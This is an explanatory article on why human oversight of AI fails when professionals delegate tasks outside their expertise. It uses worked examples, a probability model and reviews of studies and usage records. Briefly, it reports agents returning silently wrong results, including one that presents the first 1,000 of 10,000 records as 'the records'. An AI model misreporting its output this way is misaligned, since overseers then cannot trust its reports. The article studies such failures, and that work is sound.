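# Oversight gaps when professionals delegate peripheral tasks to AI

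## Peripheral tasks and the two ways supervision can fail

People in skilled occupations use artificial intelligence (AI) both for the work they trained for and for peripheral tasks, such as producing scripts, letters, spreadsheets and reference lists. A person who delegates a task to AI and is responsible for the result is that task's overseer. Laws and workplace rules often rely on the overseer to catch the AI's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of AI in high-risk uses. Oversight works only if the overseer can recognise a mistake and looks closely enough to find it. Two examples show how each condition can fail.

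A biologist has measured gene activity in cells that received a drug and in cells that received only the carrier liquid, called the vehicle. She does not program, so she asks an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, to write a script that finds which genes changed. The agent uses DESeq2, an R package for this analysis. According to the package's manual on Bioconductor, R chooses the reference group alphabetically unless the script names one. "Drug" comes before "vehicle", so the script uses the drugged cells as the baseline. Every gene whose activity the drug raised now appears lowered, and vice versa. The p-values stay the same, the script finishes without an error message, and the chart looks like those in published papers. DESeq2 prints the direction of the comparison above the results table, but the biologist would have to know that this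 line matters, and she won't see it if the script saves only the chart.

A physician opens the clinic's inbox between two appointments. An AI tool has drafted a reply to a patient's question about blood-pressure tablets, and the draft tells the patient to keep taking one that the physician stopped last month. Any physician who compared the draft with the patient's chart would see the mistake, but this one has thirty messages left, reads only the first line, and signs.

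The biologist has a competence gap because she inspects the output without the knowledge to recognise its errors. The physician has the necessary knowledge but does not inspect the output closely enough to use it, which is an attention gap.

### What makes a task peripheral

A core task is one that a person's training and role equip them to do and judge. A peripheral task supports the core task but falls outside the person's training or main attention. The biologist's script is peripheral because she never learned to program, and the physician's reply is peripheral because the patients in the consulting room take priority.

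Whether a task is peripheral depends on who does it. For a bioinformatician, who trained in this kind of analysis, the script is core work, and checking which group serves as the control is routine. The reply is also core work for a nurse whose job is to answer patients' messages.

Job titles and seniority are poor guides to which AI work a person can check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave one data-science assignment to 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, and measured each person's skill at that kind of task, or task-relevant expertise. The assignment was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, from data that do not record who left. When the researchers gave an agent only the brief, it invented the missing record from the same columns it then used for prediction,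 and reported accuracy of about 90 percent or more. That figure is meaningless because the model is predicting its own inputs, a flaw that a designer with twenty years' experience may be unable to see.

The distinction between core and peripheral tasks also applies within a profession. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, the AI company Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers. One said that they did not know Git or Linux, two everyday tools in their field, very well and relied on the company's model Claude to make up for it. The interviewees disagreed about whether this was wise. Some used Claude to save time in what the company calls "peripheral" domains, while others kept to familiar work where they could verify the result.

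### Telling the two gaps apart

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. Self-control includes being in a position to keep one's attention on the task. The paper's example is someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The biologist and the physician can both reject what the AI produced, and both mean well. Their failures look the same from the outside, but the biologist lacks epistemic access, while the physician lacks the attention that is part of self-control. The two cases fit these conditions only loosely, since a physician who skims a letter also ends up not knowing what is wrong with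 it.

One way to tell the two failures apart is to imagine telling the overseer that the output contains an error and giving them an hour to find it. The physician would find it in a minute, but the biologist could spend the whole hour on the code without finding it. More time, fewer messages or a well-placed warning might therefore help the physician. The biologist needs a competent reviewer, meaning a person, test or AI system shown to detect the relevant kind of error, and a routing rule for deciding which outputs go to which reviewer before anyone uses them. Alternatively, she needs a method that lets her judge work she could not judge unaided, which is the aim of research on scalable oversight.

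A person with a competence gap can still catch some kinds of error, though. If the biologist knows that the drug raises a certain gene's expression, she will question a chart that shows it falling. But she may not notice that the script left out a correction for samples processed on different days, because the resulting gene list could still look sensible.

It also matters whether someone without the expertise can verify the result by other means. In *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, Ravindran classifies AI use by the user's expertise and by how easily the task can be checked, and applies the label "danger zone" only to novices on tasks that call for judgment. He considers novices better off on tasks with checkable answers, although they may miss omissions. The essay is opinion and offers no measurements, but the distinction is useful. A lawyer who doesn't know how a citation tool works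 can still look up whether the cited case exists.

Workers describe both gaps. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) asked 319 knowledge workers what kept them from thinking critically about AI output. Barriers to inspecting the output, such as too little domain knowledge, were cited by 58 people. Other reasons concerned attention and motive: 55 people thought the task trivial, 44 lacked time, 14 regarded the AI's contribution as secondary to their goals, and 11 did not see checking as part of their job. Because these are counts of reasons people volunteered, they establish that both kinds of reason exist but are weak evidence of which one lets more errors through.

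### Who used to do this work

Biologists who could not program used to take their data to a statistician or a bioinformatician, and physicians had secretaries and transcriptionists. These colleagues saved time, but they also used their own expertise to check the work as they did it. For example, a statistician would have asked which group was the control.

Medical dictation offers a rare measurement of what such a person contributed. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from two American health care organisations as software transcribed the physician's dictation, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The software's version had 7.4 errors per 100 words (8,161 in total). The rate fell to 0.4 after the transcriptionist's edit (461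 errors) and to 0.3 after the physician's review (328 errors).

Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors, those that could plausibly affect a patient's care, from 468 to 41, and physicians reduced it from 41 to 21. The physicians' review therefore removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them, but under a third of all errors. This is what one would expect of readers who attend to the medicine and pass over the prose. The numbers at this last stage are small, and nobody can tell from them how many of the original 8,161 errors the physicians would have caught alone. That matters because in the other common arrangement, which Zhou and colleagues describe but did not test, physicians dictate straight into the record and edit the text without a transcriptionist.

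AI tools spread that second arrangement to many other kinds of work. The tool does the work a colleague used to do, and the person who asked for it has to check it, even though they may have gone to a colleague because they could not do it themselves. Anthropic's staff said that Claude had become the first place they took questions they once put to colleagues, and backend engineers, who normally write the parts of software that users never see, were building user interfaces. Staff at an AI company are hardly typical, and not everyone who uses AI loses a colleague's check. Many laboratories never had a statistician to ask, and Anthropic's staff estimated that 27 percent of their AI-assisted work would not have happened without the tool. In such cases, it is fairer to compare the AI's work with an amateur's script, or with no script, than with a colleague's work.

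### Silent errors and escaped errors

Some failures are easy to notice. DESeq2, for example, needs the samples in the same order in two tables, and in the manual's example a mismatch would make later steps stop with an error. The alphabetical baseline is a silent error, a mistake that leaves the output looking complete and raises no warning. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes another case, in which a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent passes them on as "the records".

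Silent errors are common in AI data analysis, at least on hard tasks. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited an existing data-analysis agent on 1,054 benchmark tasks. The agent scored zero on 580, and in 405 of those it delivered a normal-looking wrong result. In one case, it had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but instead paired each entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows.

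Research in the biologist's own field supports this. *OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 97 long analyses from published studies, most of them involving gene-expression data. Without feedback on wrong answers, the best model averaged 0.57 out of 1. The agents seldom failed to submit an answer. Most of their errors were in the analysis itself, and the most common was returning far more or far fewer results than the question required. *BixBench3* (2026), a similar benchmark, has a category for the biologist's exact problem, in which the agent uses the right method with the wrong comparison, reference or filter. These analyses are much longer than her one script, so the scores do not predict how often an agent would get it wrong, but the errors suggest what a mistake would look like.

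A silent error does no damage if the overseer finds it. An escaped error passes the overseer's check and goes into use, as when the letter reaches the patient or the chart goes into the paper. Whether an error is silent depends only on the output, but whether it escapes also depends on the overseer.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on six small programming tasks. By design, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two, and silently wrong in two, where it passed the automatic checks but violated a less obvious requirement. Participants were told that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

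Gaps in both competence and attention seem to have contributed to these results. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, which suggests that competence matters, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Attention appears to matter as well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. That drop happened too quickly to be explained by a change in their ability to read Python.

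### Automation bias and automation complacency

Two older concepts from research on automated systems describe lapses in attention and judgment. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists three signs: a person is monitoring the system, monitors it less than they should, and performs worse as a result. A physician who has signed two hundred faultless drafts and no longer reads them is complacent. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, complacency among clinicians is worst when the system is generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and the end of their shift is near. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A physician shows this bias if they remember stopping a tablet that the draft still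 includes, but decide that the computer must have the newer medication list.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The studies it reviewed predate AI that writes letters and code, so their results may not fully apply to such systems. If they do, experts also have trouble supervising AI in their core work, and the difference between core and peripheral tasks could be smaller than the biologist's case suggests.

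### Three claims in one hypothesis

The idea that human supervision fails mainly on peripheral work contains three separate claims:

1. Checks are weaker on peripheral work, in the sense that overseers catch a smaller share of the errors in it.
2. More errors escape there.
3. More harm results there.

The first can be true while the other two are false. How many errors go uncaught depends on how often the AI makes them and how often the overseer misses them, and AI may be more reliable on a routine script than on the open scientific question the script serves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that people in other occupations succeeded at coding tasks at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Success meant accomplishing what the person set out to do, so a session that produced a reversed comparison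 might count as a success as long as nobody noticed the error. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer bad results from weak checks.

Harm depends on what the error affects and on who checks the work next. In the dictation study, only 468 of the 8,161 errors could plausibly have affected a patient's care, even before anyone edited the notes. The biologist may well repeat her main finding with a different laboratory method before she publishes, which would reveal the reversal. The patient has no such second check and may simply take the tablet. The third claim could also hold without the second, if errors in peripheral work are few but occur where no one else will check.

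Each claim therefore needs its own measurements. Researchers can test the first by planting known errors and counting how many of them people catch. The second requires auditing work that people have already used or sent, and the third requires tracing the consequences of that work. Asking overseers how carefully they checked is much easier, but the programmers who missed silent defects were confident too, which is a reason not to rely on the answers.

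## Theory: why checking might be weaker on peripheral work, and why it might not

A simple model separates the ways in which an AI's mistakes get past an overseer. Let *e* be the probability that an output contains an error, *v* the probability that the overseer inspects it, and *d* the probability that an inspection catches an error that is there. The overseer catches an error with probability *vd* and misses it with probability 1 − *vd*. The chance that an output contains an error that escapes is therefore

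*e*(1 − *vd*).

The physician who signs after reading one line has a low *v*, and the biologist who cannot read code has a low *d*. The model also separates the three claims in the hypothesis. Checks are weaker on peripheral work if *vd* is lower there. More errors escape if *e*(1 − *vd*) is higher. More harm results if *e*(1 − *vd*)*L* is higher, where *L* is the loss that an escaped error causes.

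Suppose the biologist asks an AI to draft the central claim of her paper, about what the drug does to the cells, and to write the script behind that claim. The claim is core work for her, and the script is peripheral. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | *e* | *v* | *d* | Share of errors caught (*vd*) | Chance of an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core claim | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 63% | 0.037 |
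| Script | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.045 |
| Script, with a more reliable AI | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.027 |

In the first two rows, the AI makes half as many errors in scripts as in claims, but more script errors escape because the biologist catches so few. In the last row, her checking is just as poor, but fewer errors escape than in her core work. The same number of errors escape in both tasks when the AI's error rate on scripts is about 0.041.

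Because *v* and *d* multiply, inspecting more of the work helps little when the person cannot recognise the errors. If the biologist inspected every script instead of half of them, the chance of an escaped error would fall only from 0.045 to 0.040. The reduction would be much larger for a physician who would recognise 95 percent of the mistakes in draft letters but inspects one letter in five. With the same error rate of 0.05, inspecting every letter would cut the chance of an escaped error from about 0.041 to 0.0025.

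Checking also takes time. It prevents a loss only if there is an error and the overseer catches it, so a check is worthwhile when it takes less time than it can be expected to save, *e* × *d* × *L*. Suppose an escaped error in either job would mean 50 hours of repeated work for the biologist. She should then be willing to spend up to 3.5 hours checking the claim (0.10 × 0.7 × 50) but only half an hour on the script (0.05 × 0.2 × 50). If she read code well enough to catch 70 percent of its errors, she should be willing to spend up to 1.75 hours on the script. Low competence therefore also reduces the incentive to check, and an overseer who seems careless may be responding sensibly to her limited ability to find errors.

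Her estimate of *e* is also likely to be wrong, because she knows only about the errors she has caught. In the example, one script in 20 contains an error, but she catches an error in only one in 200. If she took that for the true rate, the half hour would shrink to three minutes.

The model assumes that the overseer is equally likely to inspect sound and faulty outputs, but a script that crashes gets attention at once. It also treats errors as random, although an AI may be consistently worse at some kinds of work than at others.

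### Why overseers may not look

Research on how people supervise machines predates delegation to AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants and aircraft where automation had left human operators to watch for trouble. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge also described complacency among operators of reliable systems. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

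The half-hour limit may not apply to someone checking a letter, since that task differs from watching a dial. The observation about logs seems more transferable. If a clinic requires a signature on every AI-drafted reply, the signatures show only that someone clicked, much like the figures in an operator's log.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Peripheral work meets this condition almost by definition, since it supports another task the person is trying to get done. On this account, the physician and the biologist would both check the same output more closely if it were their only work that day.

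People can also face competing demands during core work. A radiologist with a long queue of scans, for example, may be using AI on the task she trained for. The theory predicts a lower *v* on peripheral work only if people who run short of attention take it from peripheral work first. That seems likely, but Parasuraman and Manzey's finding doesn't establish it.

### Why a closer look may not help

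Bainbridge also asked whether an unskilled operator can monitor a process at all. To notice that it is going wrong, the operator must know how it should behave, which takes special training or a display of the target values. Operators build this knowledge through practice and feedback, and it fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A biologist who has never programmed starts out with the same disadvantage as those later operators.

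Checking is also harder when the machine is better at the job than its supervisor. Companies install automatic control because it outperforms the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure it is working. The operator can't follow every decision, and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that this is an impossible task if the company brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A control system can mask a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. A reversed comparison in a script is even harder to notice, because nothing ever goes out of range.

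In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) addresses the same difficulty by asking how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which the novice can't judge, from exoteric ones, which the novice can check. For the biologist, "this model should include the processing date" is esoteric, while "this gene went up" may be exoteric if she has measured that gene before.

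A novice who cannot judge experts' statements can still look for evidence about the experts. Goldman considers how they argue, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right. Several of these are poor guides to AI output. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also give the quick, smooth answers that suggest mastery. An AI's fluent writing about statistics gives the biologist this weak kind of evidence and little else.

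She could ask another AI model for a second opinion. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out when such agreement should count. Suppose the first model says a script is correct. The second model's agreement is further evidence only if that model is more likely to agree when the script is correct than when it is faulty. If it approves 90 percent of the first model's correct scripts and also 90 percent of its faulty ones, its approval is not evidence that the script is right. If it approves only 30 percent of the faulty ones, its approval triples the odds that the script is right. (These percentages are invented too.) But a novice seldom knows which case applies.

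Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that this kind of obstacle is general. Judging whether experts agree for independent reasons requires detailed knowledge of how people in their field rely on one another, which differs between, say, computational linguistics and the study of glaciers. Levy thinks people use Goldman's criteria to extend their existing trust to new sources, and that the criteria work well only for those who already trust the right sources. If so, a biologist who trusts the wrong tool cannot count on common-sense rules about experts to correct her mistake.

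Economists use the term "credence goods" for services that put the buyer in this position. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them as goods and services where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. Car repair is the usual example. The customer can tell whether the car runs again, but not whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. The mechanic may do too little, do more than the car needs, or charge for work they didn't do.

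A buyer who can make the diagnosis may not face this problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was one third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. One would expect this gap if knowledgeable buyers turn down unnecessary treatment, although physicians' families may also need a different amount of surgery from other people.

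*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experiment on markets for expert services, points out that these markets increasingly include AI. Unlike a mechanic, a coding agent has no repair bill to pad, so the relevant risk is that it does too little, for example by leaving out the correction for samples processed on different days. The biologist is also worse off than the car owner, because her script produces a clean chart even without the correction, while a badly repaired car still makes a strange noise.

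Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest under certain conditions. One is that the customer can verify which treatment the expert provided, or that the expert is liable for providing too little. Neither protection fits the biologist's case well. She can see the code but can't tell what it does, and as the overseer she answers to readers if it is wrong.

### When a check is worth its cost

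If low competence lowers the incentive to check, people should check more when checking takes less effort or brings more benefit. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 online workers, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants saw mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI's suggestion about which was real. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people achieved alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

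Participants accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones, which took less effort to solve alone. Some participants saw the AI's proposed path as a highlighted line on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error. The line made no clear difference on easy and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest ones, which took the most effort to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right…") contained the same information but were harder to follow, and people who received them accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the line.

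In one version, the line changed colour as soon as it crossed a wall. Participants accepted none of the wrong suggestions, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

These results support the idea that people decide whether to check partly by weighing the effort against the stakes. They are less informative about competence, because the researchers chose mazes so that nobody would need special knowledge, and a participant who tried hard enough could find any error. The biologist may try just as hard and find nothing, and we can't tell from these experiments how quickly people in her position give up.

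In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop a fuller mathematical model in which a worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. They assume a single rational worker and an AI with a fixed probability of success. More effort makes the worker more likely to detect an error, but the gains diminish and the burden on the worker grows. A worker who detects an error redoes the task by hand.

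In the notation used above, the chance that a delegated task ends in failure is *e*(1 − *φp*). Here *φ* is the probability of detecting an error at the chosen level of effort, which corresponds to *vd*, and *p* is the probability that the worker then does the task correctly. The simple model left out *p*, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, so that overseers can fix whatever they find. When they can't, checking is worth less. Huang and colleagues consider only workers for whom the task was worth doing by hand before AI, which excludes a biologist who could never have written the script. For her, *p* is close to zero, and finding an error helps only if the agent or another person can fix it.

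Huang and colleagues' main result is that the worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task by hand, delegate it and check, or delegate it without checking. People who are slow at the task and poor at checking delegate without checking. The choice between working by hand and delegating is all or nothing, so a small difference in ability can lead to very different behaviour.

In the paper's illustration, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. By delegating without a check, the worker therefore loses 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units on average. A worker who is poor at checking will delegate unchecked whenever doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. For the employer, however, success is worth 26 units more than failure, and the employer bears only 30 percent of the burden of the worker's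 effort. If the task takes 1.5 units of effort, unchecked delegation leaves the worker 0.1 units better off and the employer about 2.15 units worse off.

Quality falls in this example because each worker does what is best for them and bears only part of the loss, not because anyone is biased or mistaken about the AI. Huang and colleagues also show that a more capable AI can lower quality by leading people who are poor at checking to stop doing the task themselves, even though the AI is still less reliable than they are. A slight gain in checking ability can have the same effect. When the researchers let workers overestimate the AI, quality fell in a wider range of cases.

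The result applies to many peripheral tasks, since people are often both slow at them and poor at checking them. But it is a mathematical argument, and Huang and colleagues do not estimate how many real workers fall into each group. They also assume that checking ability stays constant, but someone who reviews scripts every week may get better at checking them.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

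Any of the terms in the model could favour peripheral work. For instance, *d* should be low only if the overseer has to judge the output by reading it, and there is often an easier way. Goldman points out that whether a statement is esoteric depends on a person's situation. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell whether it works after a repair.

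A lot of peripheral work, like the air conditioner, is easy to test. A user can see whether a script has renamed the files, or compare a spreadsheet's total with one added up by hand. Core work often has no such test. For example, there may be no quick way to find out whether the biologist has correctly explained what the drug does. Suppose she runs her script on an old dataset whose answer she knows, and this raises *d* from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of an escaped error then falls from 0.045 to 0.030. That is lower than the chance for her core claim, even though she still tests only half of her scripts.

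The advantage depends on having the right test. Running the script on known data would expose a reversed comparison, but it wouldn't expose a missing correction for processing dates if all the old samples were processed on the same day. Choosing a test that covers the likely errors can require some of the expertise that the biologist lacks.

Peripheral tasks may also have a lower *e*, because many of them are routine and AI systems have been trained on many similar examples. In Huang and colleagues' equations, delegating without any check lowers the success rate only if the AI is less reliable than the worker, so unchecked AI output may be an improvement on a task that the worker does badly. A physician with poor Spanish who sends an unchecked AI translation could be supervising very badly and still be giving patients a better letter than before, though it may be worse than a professional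 translator's.

Unfamiliarity might make people more careful, which would raise *v*. Goldman defines a novice as someone who doesn't rely on their own opinion in the field. Such a person may expect errors and check more carefully, give the AI a smaller task, or send the output to a specialist. Similarly, in Huang and colleagues' model, workers who underestimate the AI do more of the work by hand.

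However, Levy discusses "epistemic trespassing", in which experts make confident judgments about controversies outside their own fields. Someone used to being right about cells may feel entitled to an opinion about statistics. Caution also helps little if it only leads to more reading, as when the biologist inspected every script and gained little. It helps more when it leads her to run a test or ask another person, since either can raise *d*.

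Finally, experts may check their core work less than in the worked example, because someone who is sure of the subject may glance at an AI's draft and accept it as plausible. If the biologist inspected only 40 percent of the claims the AI drafted, the chance of an escaped error in her core work would rise from 0.037 to 0.072, well above the 0.045 for her scripts. Experts can also reason badly in their own field. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put diagnostic error in medicine at around 10 to 15 percent, with three quarters of the errors resulting from how physicians think. These surveys show that experts make mistakes, but not that confidence stops them from checking an AI.

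To show how real data could supply the numbers for their model, Huang and colleagues used 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts' labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was correct in about 45 percent of cases, the AI alone in 37 percent, and the clinician with the AI's output in 40 percent. From these rates, they calculated that the clinician detected about 9 percent of the AI's errors. This figure depends on the strict definition of success and the model's assumptions, and it leaves out cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI. Still, the detection rate for a trained clinician checking core work is close to the hypothetical 10 percent for a biologist who cannot read code.

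## Usage records: how much work outside their field people give to AI

Weak checking matters more when people often give AI work they cannot check. Companies that sell AI tools keep records of what users ask for, and their researchers have begun comparing these requests with the users' jobs. The records cover far more people than any experiment could and don't rely on anyone's memory.

### Tasks from other occupations

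In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages to ChatGPT for its maker, OpenAI. The messages came from users in the United States who had stated their occupation and worked in customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing or sales.

An AI model matched each message, with up to nine earlier messages for context, to one activity in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Chin and Richmond classed a message as "generic" if the activity resembled work that most of the occupation groups do. They classed the rest as "within occupation" if O*NET links the activity, or a very similar one, to the sender's occupation, and as "cross-occupation" if not.

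Generic work made up 61.5 percent of the messages, work within the sender's occupation 21.8 percent, and work from another occupation 16.8 percent. Among the messages specific to an occupation, 43.5 percent concerned work outside the sender's own.

That second share varied widely between groups. It was 77 percent for customer-experience workers, 75 percent for designers, 69 percent for human resources, 56 percent for legal workers and 53 percent for marketers. Marketing and engineering tasks spread furthest beyond their own fields. Engineering tasks accounted for 28 percent of designers' non-generic messages and 20 to 22 percent of those from finance and customer-experience workers.

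Workplace size made a smaller difference. Among users who sent a typical number of messages, 18.9 percent of all messages were cross-occupation in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts, and 16.3 percent in workspaces with more than 100. Among the heaviest users, the share did not change steadily with workspace size. Chin and Richmond suggest people in small organisations may turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. If so, there may also be nobody with the right expertise to check the AI's output.

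Some of these tasks are easier to check than others. Fixing computer problems was among the three most common engineering tasks in every group outside engineering, and anyone can see whether a program opens again. Calculating financial data was equally common among people outside finance, but a wrong formula can produce a believable total. Chin and Richmond did not observe whether people used the output, how good it was, or whether a specialist reviewed it.

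The crossover count also leaves out much of the work where an attention gap is likely. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) treats writing, summarising and scheduling as too widespread to be evidence of crossover. That rule is sensible for studying how jobs change, but it excludes some peripheral tasks. For example, a letter to a patient is peripheral to a physician's work but would probably have counted as generic, though physicians were not among the eight groups.

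The peripheral share of these messages could therefore range from about 17 percent, if no generic messages were peripheral, to 78 percent, if all were. Even this range is rough, because some designers have written marketing copy for years and can judge it well, while the Anthropic engineer who barely knew Git was getting help with a tool from their own field.

Generic work is also prominent in larger organisations. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, which Chin and Richmond did not cover. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling information together.

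People are also giving AI longer jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. Its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who are not software developers. Many of these groups started with almost no Codex use. At organisations outside OpenAI, the average legal worker still got only 1.9 percent of their AI-generated text from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT.

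An AI model also estimated how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of Codex users on personal plans who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. A day's worth of work takes much more checking than a paragraph, and there are more places where an error could go unnoticed.

### Coding by people outside software

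Anthropic found that people outside software succeed at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers, based on about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. This is the strongest observational evidence against the hypothesis, since one might expect a much larger gap in success rates if people who cannot read code let many more errors through.

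An AI model inferred each user's occupation from clues in the transcript, such as legal filings or clinical data, and had instructions not to treat coding itself as a sign of a software job. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. These figures are low because the measure requires firm evidence, which many sessions do not contain. People in software occupations reached at least partial success 89 percent of the time and everyone else 88 percent.

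Expertise in the task made more difference to success than occupation did. The model rated each user from novice to expert by how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. These figures are adjusted for the kind and value of the work, its subject, the month, and whether the user had a software occupation.

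People could get a high rating without programming skill. Anthropic's example is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a Python script must enforce, and notices when the script mishandles an unusual case. Anthropic counts the accountant as an expert at that task. On this reading, the biologist's knowledge of cells could make up for much of what she doesn't know about code.

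But the biologist may not apply her knowledge to the part of the work that contains the error. Anthropic found that users made about 70 percent of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20 percent of execution decisions, such as what code to write. She makes the planning decision of which cells to compare but leaves the agent to set the baseline, which is an execution decision.

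### How the records define success

A session counted as a verified success if the AI model judged it favourably and there was at least one firm piece of evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change in the project's history), or the user's explicit approval. A silent error can go undetected by all three. The faulty code in *Looks Fine to Me* passed its automatic checks, a commit can contain wrong code, and users may approve code they cannot judge.

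A measure like this can even make the weaker overseer look better, because it may count a missed error as a success and a caught error as a failure. Suppose a bioinformatician and the biologist each ask an agent for 100 scripts, and 20 of each person's scripts contain an error. The invented numbers below assume that the record counts a session as a failure only if the user finds an error that the agent cannot fix.

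| | Bioinformatician | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught and fixed | 10 | 1 |
| Errors caught but not fixed | 4 | 1 |
| Errors missed | 6 | 18 |
| Sessions recorded as successful | 96 | 99 |
| Scripts that are correct | 90 | 81 |

The biologist has the better record even though their scripts are worse, so the difference in how much of the work was correct could be larger than the five-point gap Anthropic found.

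The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people outside software may be less likely to save commits or run tests, so some of their successes may leave no firm evidence. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any occupation group, which Anthropic says may partly reflect a habit of telling Claude when they are satisfied. Nobody can tell from the transcripts which of these effects is larger.

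The results for expertise have a related problem. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one of its signals of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude. Happening to notice a mistake could therefore make a user look more expert and also help the session end better. The gap between novices and others fits the idea that competence matters, but some of it may come from how Anthropic measured expertise.

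Anthropic also did not observe what happened to the code after the session. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) tracked whether code was committed, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. An AI model gave 87.5 percent of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100, but only 59 percent of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit. A session can look successful even when the user discards much of the agent's code, although discarding code does not necessarily mean it failed, since programmers often try something and replace it.

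In some sessions, known as vibe coding, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. Users committed 65 percent of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56 percent when they wrote part of the code themselves. But an automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in vibe-coded work as in code that people wrote alone.

Baumann and colleagues note that the acceptance rate may be higher because the output was better targeted or because users scrutinized it less. The vulnerabilities make it hard to treat acceptance as a sign of quality. But they do not show that people working outside their field introduced them, because experienced programmers also let agents write whole projects, and the projects themselves may have differed.

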